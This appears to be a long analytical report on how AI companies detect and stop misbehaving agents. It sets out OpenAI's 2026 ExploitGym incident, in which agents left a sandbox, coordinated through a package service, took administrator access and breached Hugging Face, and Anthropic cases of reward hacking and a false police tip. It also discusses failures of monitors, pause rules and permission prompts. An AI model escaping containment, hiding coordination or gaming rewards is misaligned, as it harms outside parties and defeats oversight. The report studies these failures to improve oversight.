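The count of zero at OpenAI's highest level is partly due to how the level is defined. LLMBase describes it as meant for sophisticated behaviour such as coherent scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden aim. An agent that broke through a security barrier just to finish its task might not have qualified. By August, a likely violation of a critical boundary was enough to page three teams. This trigger is better because responders can usually find out what an agent has accessed much sooner than they can find out why.

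### Default to pause, and who pays for a false alarm

Default to pause is the rule that activity stops when people do not respond or cannot reach a conclusion in time. Whether it is a good rule depends on how much a needless pause costs compared with the harm that a justified one prevents. If p is the probability that the alarm is real, pausing is worthwhile on average when:

p × harm prevented > (1 − p) × cost of a needless pause

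This rearranges to:

p > cost of a needless pause ÷ (cost of a needless pause + harm prevented)

Suppose switching off the shop's email agent overnight costs £500 in delayed replies, and stopping a real leak saves £49,500. Pausing the agent then makes sense whenever the probability of a real leak is above 1%. Even if only 8 of every 100 alarms are real, the shop would lose £46,000 to the 92 needless pauses but prevent £396,000 of harm.

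The result changes if stopping is itself dangerous. For an agent that blocks fraudulent orders, a needless pause might cost £20,000 and a justified one save £30,000, which raises the threshold to 40%. The shop shouldn't simply switch that agent off, but could hand its work to staff or let it keep blocking orders without the power to issue refunds. The organisation has to define "pause" in advance as a state it knows to be safe.

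The calculation also treats the pause as immediate. If a pause causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, it is better to stop the agent first and investigate afterwards. OpenAI does this for customers. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that when the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review the action before continuing. Internally, people can investigate for up to 30 minutes before pausing the agent, probably because pausing a large training run can leave thousands of chips idle, while pausing one coding task inconveniences one person.

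False alarms in OpenAI's products disrupt some customers more than others, which a total doesn't show. Someone at the keyboard can review the action and continue, but when a company runs the model through the API, the interface that lets other software use it, the task stops. OpenAI acknowledges that its checks can interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks unrelated to security.

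Within a company, the team whose work stops bears the loss. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that after OpenAI moved Astra into more secure environments in August, the share of its computing chips that went to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week. Use by other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. By those figures, the company's total use fell by only about 2%, while the Astra researchers lost weeks.

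That restriction was planned, whereas a sudden stop at night would leave no time to reassign the chips. But it still shows why the team that owns a project is poorly suited to decide alone whether to pause it. A false alarm mostly hurts that team, while much of the harm from a missed incident may fall on outsiders such as Hugging Face. The monitoring team has the opposite incentive, because it loses very little from a needless pause.

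Pauses can also last much longer than the alert that caused them. After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The alarm was real, and it took that long to make sure the models could not get out the same way again. A pause caused by a false alarm should end much sooner, provided someone can establish that the alarm was false.

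By default, the inference engine rejects every research request if Control Room fails, so a fault in one service can halt work across the company even when no agent has misbehaved. Letting requests through instead would allow an agent to escape control by disabling Control Room, a serious weakness when the models under test are skilled at hacking. OpenAI hasn't published how often Control Room stops jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms, as CIOL notes, so outsiders can't weigh the disruption against the benefit.

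### Who may stop an agent, and who may restart it

Decision rights set out who can make which decision, and an organisation has to settle them before an incident. The backup engineer who sees the uploads at 02:17 may suspect that the agent should be stopped, but without clear authority has to either wake the operations director or risk blame for an outage. Either choice takes time. The research lead with a deadline next week will also find it easier to accept a rule about pauses in advance than to agree to a pause during the incident.

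Many people should have the authority to stop an agent, because most pauses are easy to undo. OpenAI decided to let responders end an experiment, and the shop could similarly let any on-call engineer revoke an agent's access without asking for approval. The engineer also needs the technical permission to do it and some assurance that a reasonable false alarm won't count against them.

Three teams paged about the same flag may disagree. OpenAI's August post does not explain what happens if the research team is certain that a flag is false and the security team isn't. One reasonable rule would let the activity continue only if all three teams agree. But the teams may all rely on the same automated summary, as several approvers of one request might. In its technical report, OpenAI promised to clarify decision rights for incidents like this, including who can pause or terminate activity, isolate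 systems, notify affected parties and approve restoration.

Restarting calls for narrower authority and more evidence. The US agencies advise organisations to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. Their guidance also calls for a structured risk assessment, and for work to start or resume only when leadership is satisfied, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. For the shop, the operations director might want to see that:

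- the engineers know how the agent sent the data and have blocked that route
- the agent has new credentials and starts without its old plan
- the monitor detects a test upload, and the stop works.

OpenAI has restarted work in stages. After July it quickly restored a limited way of running code, then checked each type of work and gave priority to safety and alignment research. It paused some training for two weeks and restarted a large training run on 28 August, after new security requirements were in place. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

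These decisions can take days, so they can go through slower channels than a page. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leadership, and a board committee oversees safety and security. This structure would be far too slow to stop an agent at 02:17. It is better suited to deciding whether to restart one, when the agent is already off and the main pressure comes from people waiting to use it again.

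## Warnings that did not stop the agents: cases from 2026

OpenAI wrote its August protocol after its staff repeatedly saw agents breaking their limits over the summer and let the work continue. The agents eventually broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Several people had a chance to stop them, and OpenAI has published enough detail to examine most of those chances individually.

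The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox and left its usual safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. Many agents looked for the answers elsewhere instead of solving the tasks as intended, and some left the sandbox to do it.

A warning can fail in four ways. In a detection failure, nobody notices the problem. In a recognition failure, someone notices it but doesn't realise how serious it is. In a hand-over failure, the information never reaches a person who can act on it. In a decision failure, someone who can act knows enough and still makes the wrong choice.

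| Date (2026) | What people at OpenAI saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents using an unsanctioned message board and the internet | The activity continued |
| 27 June | An alert, traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An administrator-level compromise of an internal service | Responders took the service offline and rebuilt it |
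| 7 July | A repaired service | The tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | No reported alert | Agents breached Hugging Face |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

Nearly everything known about these decisions comes from OpenAI. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated independently, but their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI*). Almost all their data came from 7 to 13 July, after the early warnings. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or response, and did not see its technical report before publication. Their work therefore can't confirm or contradict what OpenAI says its staff knew.

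### The sighting in late May

By 26 May, agents in training had reached the internet without permission and were leaving notes for each other on an internal service that supplies software packages. Around that time, according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw an agent using the package service as a message board and using some of the forbidden internet access.

Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack of*, write that OpenAI knew about the internet access as far back as late May. One team knew, but almost six weeks later, the leaders handling a security incident on the same service were still unaware of the message board. OpenAI's account doesn't identify the team or explain whether it had the authority to stop a training run. The team may not have recognised the sighting as serious, or it may have told someone who took it no further.

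The delay may have affected the model as well as the systems around it, because training reinforces whatever behaviour earns rewards. OpenAI trained the model behind most of the break-in while the message board and internet access were available. It later found that serious unauthorised communication, such as agents sharing data, had risen sharply over one of the training runs that contributed to the model. Stopping earlier might have prevented some of that learning, though nobody can now test this.

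According to The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, two employees emailed executives months before the break-in to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said no new security measures followed. If their account is right, the warning reached people with the authority to act, and they decided not to act on it. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company takes all security concerns seriously.

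### "Not required": 27 June

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about port scanning, in which software probes other machines for ways to connect. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The responders didn't know that agents had gained administrator access to the service the evening before. But they had investigated and understood much of what they found, including that agents supposed to work alone were communicating and that a test meant to stay in a sandbox was reaching across the network.

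OpenAI doesn't explain the advice. It may be that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so tracing the alert to ExploitGym seemed to explain it. The trace ruled out an outside intruder but didn't show whether the agents were allowed to do what they were doing. The main fault was therefore probably a failure to recognize the problem, which then led to the poor decision.

Stopping the test would have done little harm, because OpenAI could have run it again later and no customer depended on it. By the default-to-pause calculation, even a modest chance of a real escape would have justified a pause. The delay may have seemed more serious inside a company trying to release models on schedule. The run continued, and the agents kept control of the service for another eight days.

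### The restart on 7 July

The agents were so active that the service failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone or something had gained administrator access. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. On 5 and 6 July they blocked the weaknesses they had found, and OpenAI reported one of them to the software's developer. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

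The repair of the compromised service was quick and competent. However, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. On-call responders had identified the board eight days earlier, but the hand-over within the security response had failed.

That probably affected the restart. Leaders who believe they have a faulty service will fix it and carry on. If they know that agents have been cooperating to get around their limits, they have a reason to keep the agents off until someone understands why. Rebuilding the service also happened to wipe the message board, removing the clearest sign of cooperation from the live system.

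OpenAI's timeline includes a hint that the repair might not hold. On 6 July, before the tests resumed, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were back on the internet. OpenAI doesn't say who approved the restart.

### The breach and the shutdown

OpenAI reports no alert from its own systems while the agents were breaking into Hugging Face, so this part of the case was a detection failure. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The monitors covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests.

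Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Nobody had yet connected the intrusion with OpenAI's agents. Sources told Reuters that OpenAI noticed what its agents had done only after someone had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

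At 12:03 UTC on 19 July (5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based), a security tool flagged unusual activity involving accounts for the package service. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's sensors, and took full control of an underlying machine. OpenAI later introduced a half-hour limit. Under that limit, a team paged at 12:03 would have had to pause the tests by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets, according to the timeline.

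OpenAI's timeline doesn't show how much of the five and a half hours was spent reaching someone, investigating, or finding the right runs to stop. The full shutdown took much longer. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with this family of models was shut down, but they later found another version still in use and stopped it on 29 July.

### Whether this was alert fatigue

The published record does not show alert fatigue. The June responders traced their alert to its source, and the July responders took the compromised service offline the same day. But OpenAI's reports don't include how many alerts the on-call staff were receiving or how many were false, so outsiders can't rule fatigue out. Staff who see constant alerts from hacking tests could easily come to treat them all as routine.

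The evidence more strongly suggests that people did not recognise the signals as serious and did not get them to the right leaders. OpenAI largely accepts this. It concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and its summary, published the same day, changes "could" to "should" and lists weaknesses in escalation among the causes.

A written rule that certain behaviour always goes to a senior safety or security leader might have changed the advice on 27 June, but sending people fewer alerts would not have. OpenAI is now developing triggers for this kind of escalation, and its examples include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. Both the May sighting and the June alert would have triggered escalation.

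### Whether an earlier page would have helped

OpenAI says its new monitoring would have sent a page more than a day before the breach, which would have left plenty of time to stop the test. But OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made this claim. During the investigation, it used hindsight to make the monitor that searched its old records better at finding this kind of behaviour. If the live monitors benefited from that work, OpenAI partly tested them on a case it had tuned them to catch.

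The claim also lacks a count of false alarms. A single alert is likely to get more attention than one that arrives with forty others from the same hacking tests.

It is less certain what the person answering the page would have done. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, on-call staff had an alert and a correct account of its source, but they advised against stopping. Whoever answered a page on 9 July might have taken the same view of hacking tests.

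Under OpenAI's August rule, responders pause if in doubt, which makes a repeat less likely. The activity in June was real, so the rule should have led to a pause if it had been in force and the alert had received the highest severity. The rule would still have failed if a responder had treated "it's only ExploitGym" as proof of a false positive. Responders therefore need to agree beforehand that an alert is a false positive only if the agents did not cross the boundary, and that the reason for a crossing does not matter.

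In September, a model in training got online, and a person was soon reviewing the alert. But the automatic stop failed, and engineers took about two and a half hours to halt the run by hand, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*.

Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI then revised its procedures for intervening. The company had also found similar cases that its monitors had rated as less severe than it expected. In some of them, the alert was assessed as a failed attempt to get out because the agent had not obtained the information it wanted. As in June, a plausible explanation hid the important fact, which here was that the agent's requests had reached outside services.

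### Flags that Anthropic's reviewers dismissed

Reviewers at Anthropic rejected correct warnings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company checks its training environments, the tasks on which a model practises and earns rewards. If an environment has a loophole, the model can earn rewards by cheating and may learn to cheat elsewhere too. Automated monitors flag suspect environments, and a person decides whether each flag is right.

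By spring 2026 this system was "under strain". Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could vet them, and problems appeared faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April the company froze changes for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs. Even so, Anthropic found cases in which reviewers had dismissed flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

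This looks more like alert fatigue than anything in OpenAI's account does, because reviewers had to judge a growing number of flags from monitors that were sometimes wrong. But Anthropic doesn't say how many flags each reviewer handled or how many they wrongly dismissed. The reviewers may have been tired, or the criteria for dismissing a flag may have been too loose.

Anthropic is tightening those criteria and expects to work with the people responsible for the environments to make its monitors more precise. It needs to do both because stricter criteria make each review slower. If the monitors didn't also raise fewer false flags, the backlog would grow and reviewers would have more reason to rush.

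An experiment by Anthropic gives some idea of the harm that wrongly dismissing a flag could do. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had cheated in or that quality checks had found vulnerable. In cybersecurity simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations. A few flawed environments among many good ones would probably do much less damage than 80 together, but the result supports making flags hard to dismiss. Wrongly dismissing a flag may lead to a model being rewarded repeatedly for cheating, which is worse than the unnecessary check that follows from wrongly upholding one.

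Anthropic has also acted on a warning. In February, its staff noticed that a model in training was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and padding its answers with disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. They discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version of the model.

In other cases, Anthropic's staff had no warning to assess. Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during hacking tests, and the earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic began the review that uncovered them on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It could act within hours once someone had read the transcripts, but after the tests it had generally run only automated reviews on a sample of them.

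### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Late on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about an unsolved murder. The model claimed to recall seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, but the page described no suspect (Search Engine Journal, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

Anthropic had instructed the model to invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected webpages. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Based on the transcript, Anthropic believes the model was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone.

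No one at Anthropic approved the tip or ignored an alert about it, because the company did not learn of it for more than two months. Requiring human approval for every form sent to a live website would have stopped the tip, provided the reviewer read it.

Better instructions might not have been enough. In another evaluation, Anthropic told the same model to stop before the final submission, but the model still submitted forms several times because it expected one more confirmation page. Asking people to approve every form in an automated test could produce a great many requests, so keeping such tests off live websites is simpler. Anthropic ended the process that had produced the tip, and in October it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

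Anthropic also tested new blocking tools on the cases it had reported, and the tools stopped every one, according to ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Like OpenAI's replay, this test covered only known cases, so it doesn't show how the tools would handle behaviour nobody has found yet, or how often they would block harmless work.

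The harm in Philadelphia was small because the website marked the tip as spam and never passed it to investigators. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the police found the tip in the site's records only after Anthropic told them about it. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

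Most of that delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew. The company discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* (2026). OpenAI took slightly longer overall in the case of an Australian government health portal, which one of its agents entered without permission on 18 June, but it spent less of the time finding out and more of it before telling anyone:

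| Affected organisation | Event to discovery by the AI company | Discovery to notification |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day |
| Australian health portal | 54 days | 30 days |
| Philadelphia police | 72 days | 9 days |

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the Trump administration now requires AI companies to notify affected parties. In the Philadelphia case, perfect compliance with a duty to notify would have shortened the 81-day delay by nine days. Anthropic could have avoided the other 72 days only by noticing the tip sooner.

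## Do people read permission prompts? Evidence from coding agents

The cases from 2026 depended on a few decisions by a few people. Coding agents provide much more evidence because their users answer permission prompts all day and the software can record the answers.

### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic ran an experiment on permission prompts before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage.

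The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it had allowed. The other two outcomes follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
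| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either reviewer could stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943, six more than auto mode alone and 800 more than the person alone.

If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught 13.6% of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 16. They caught only six (5%). The commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, so the second reviewer added less than the formula for independent approvers would suggest.

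Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it planted. If the list was short, one unusually easy or hard command could have changed both percentages a lot.

### How much of this is fatigue

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same throughout. The drop in the testers' refusals fits the usual account of alert fatigue, but five out of six testers were already approving a clearly dangerous command near the start, before the session could have tired them.

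By a rough calculation, the decline during sessions accounts for about 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%. If everyone had refused at the early rate of 17%, the testers would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143. Even among people who had seen 50 prompts, most of those who missed the command would probably have missed it earlier too.

Some of the early misses could still be due to fatigue from before the study, since someone who has spent a year clicking "yes" in coding tools brings that habit with them. Other participants may not have understood the command, or may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much harm.

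Fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised the position of the dangerous command, or whether the testers who reached 50 prompts resembled the rest. People who approve everything without reading get through more prompts in an hour, so the late group may have contained more of them, and they might have missed the command at the fifth prompt too. A better test would randomly assign testers to see the command after five prompts or after sixty, and check whether more people dropped out of the longer sessions. Even then, the result could reflect automation bias as well as fatigue.

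A rise in missed threats can look like fatigue but have another cause. In the browser game behind scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock. They missed more threats towards the end, regardless of how many commands they had reviewed. If the number of prompts were responsible, the decline should have started after roughly the same number for everyone. Scalex.dev suggests that players may have been rushing as time ran out.

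### Whether people take more care with their own code

The testers had little to lose, because the code wasn't theirs. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that 82.2% of software practitioners are more willing to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% are more careful at work than on personal projects. If the testers thought the same way, 13.6% may understate how often they would catch a threat to their own company's database. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

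What developers report about their own habits is only moderately reassuring. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is probably higher because people were judging themselves. But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain privileges, so many are at least trying to save their attention for the requests that matter.

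That attention doesn't always follow the risk. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 64% of 203 developers said they often approve at least one kind of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, not significantly different from the 67% among the rest. Careful code review won't necessarily reveal a harmful action, because a command that reads a password file may leave no trace in the finished code.

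Developers who work on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven kinds of action in the survey. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

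These surveys rely on self-reports, but they still make it doubtful that owning the code would raise a catch rate of 13.6% to a comfortable level.

### People catch more when bad requests are common

Independent experiments have found much higher catch rates when dangerous requests came up often. One was a game that recorded 409,000 decisions in more than 40,000 plays. Players knew that some commands were threats, and about a third were. The average player caught two-thirds of the threats.

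*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the tasks required. Another group saw only ten prompts because a model had approved the other eight actions. That group blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, so fewer prompts did not lead to better decisions, at least over such a short session.

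In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set, and volunteers who saw a conventional prompt refused 45% of those.

| Experiment | How common the bad requests were | Share people caught |
|---|---|---|
| scalex.dev | About 34% of commands | About 66% |
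| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 requests | 45% |
| Anthropic | One prompt per session | 13.6% |

The table can't show exactly how much the frequency of bad requests matters, because the experiments used different people and commands and defined a bad request differently. In Yan's experiment, 88% of the people asked to approve each action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had requested but many users would be happy to have. Only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. The pattern in the table still makes sense, since someone who has just seen a bad request is likely to look for the next one, while someone who has approved forty harmless commands has little reason to.

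It also seems that people can tell Anthropic's planted commands are dangerous when they look. In the game, players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, whereas Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of commands that the company describes as clearly dangerous. The two sets of commands differed, but such a large gap suggests that most of the testers weren't looking for danger.

People notice even less when nothing prompts suspicion. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 participants everyday tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with help from an agent that an attacker had compromised. They did not present the study as a security test. Only 8.6% of participants noticed the deception, although 75.3% had felt confident they could spot the risks of AI. The participants were judging an agent's work rather than approving its commands, so the figure isn't directly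 comparable with Anthropic's.

A visible failure can restore attention, but perhaps only briefly. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 programmers supervising a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that still passed the checks provided. The programmers found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 tasks. They succeeded in 12 of 24 tasks that came straight after one in which the checks had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small and some tasks were much harder than others, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

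The programmers usually couldn't tell when they had missed something. They handed over faulty code 43 times, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. An organisation therefore can't find careless reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are.

### When the prompt leaves out the problem

In one of Hossain and colleagues' scenarios, the user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool is allowed, the recipient is approved, and the file name looks ordinary, so someone who reads every word of the prompt could still approve it.

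The researchers compared four prompts, each used by 20 people:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

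Unsafe approvals fell by more than half between the first prompt and the last. Most of that improvement came from giving people more facts. The last step only reorganised those facts and may have made no difference, since the estimate of its effect ranged from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 more. People also took about twice as long to answer the better prompts and refused slightly more harmless requests.

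People can also overlook information that is on the screen. Players of the game most often missed the threat in "npm run analyze", which runs a script stored in the project. The agent's history, just above the prompt, showed that the script sent data to an outside address, but players still approved the command 64.7% of the time. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which covers three user studies, reports that people felt overwhelmed by long records of an agent's actions and missed errors in them. A display redesigned to make the detail easier to navigate made people more confident, especially when they were wrong.

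### What a 97% approval rate can show

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's August announcement. The company's earlier article on building auto mode reported 93%. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe commands, but believes a rate this high means many users are approving them by reflex.

A high approval rate alone can't show that people aren't reading the prompts. Suppose two people each answer 1,000 prompts, five of which are dangerous. The first refuses all five, along with 25 harmless commands that weren't what they wanted. The second refuses 30 harmless commands and approves all five dangerous ones. Both have an approval rate of 97%. A high rate can also occur without boredom, since OpenAI's automatic reviewer approved 99% of requests in the company's illustration.

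The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have made fewer objectionable requests. Auto mode became available between the two measurements, so the people still answering prompts in August may have been a different group.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more. That is plausible, since a plan appears once, at a natural pause, and concerns choices the user has opinions about. But a rejected plan is usually not dangerous, and the user may just want a different approach, so the 39% doesn't show that people would notice a harmful step in a plan.

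### Standing permissions and bypass modes

Many users have stopped seeing the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules are very broad. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow everything run through an interpreter such as Python, which amounts to nearly the same thing. (It isn't clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule.)

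Sixty-two percent of users have at least once turned on the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. People can't catch anything at a prompt that never appears, so the share they catch across all sessions is probably lower than the 13.6% from the experiment.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. Wu and colleagues note that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them may therefore have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. Like alerts, this kind of monitoring works best for harm that builds up slowly.

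People outside software may use standing permissions differently. In Yan's experiment, a third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions still came to them as prompts. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved every action. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, 133 did so after a participant approved them at a prompt. The experiment doesn't show why the people who wrote rules were more lenient. Yan also recruited some of them later, without random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start.

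### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in actual use, which avoids the problem of testers working on someone else's code. It reviewed sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity score of seven out of ten meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a production database.

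Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also higher in manual sessions at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

Flagged sessions aren't a random sample, however, and the two percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, six of which contained serious harm. If the systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would be 6% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode. Auto mode would look more than twice as safe even though the rate of harm was identical. Anthropic doesn't report the total number of sessions in each mode or how many its systems flagged.

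Users also chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's collection of customer stories, describes Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto who leaves auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. Engineers like Kunsman would make manual sessions look worse, because a mistake in production is more likely to be serious. Some of the harm in manual sessions may also have come from commands that a standing permission let through without a prompt, rather than from users failing to read prompts.

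The comparison is therefore weak evidence that auto mode prevents harm. It is more useful as a check on the experiment, because these figures would probably have looked different if auto mode were much worse with real projects than with planted commands.

### A vendor testing its own product

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, according to Vorwerck, and an agent that works longer does more of what customers pay for. But the company used an outside vendor to run the sessions, and it has also published unflattering results about auto mode, including the 17% miss rate on real overeager actions.

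Simon Willison (2026), a developer who writes independently about AI tools, readily accepts the main conclusion. He considers auto mode better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of auto mode, used tasks that made the user's goal clear but left the exact targets or the level of risk unclear. It found far higher miss rates than Anthropic had reported, though it tested an earlier version and the tasks were deliberately difficult. Still, the 89% applies to clearly dangerous commands, and a classifier is likely to do worse when the danger depends on what the user meant. Users who read the prompt could do better than the classifier on such tasks,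 because they know what they meant.

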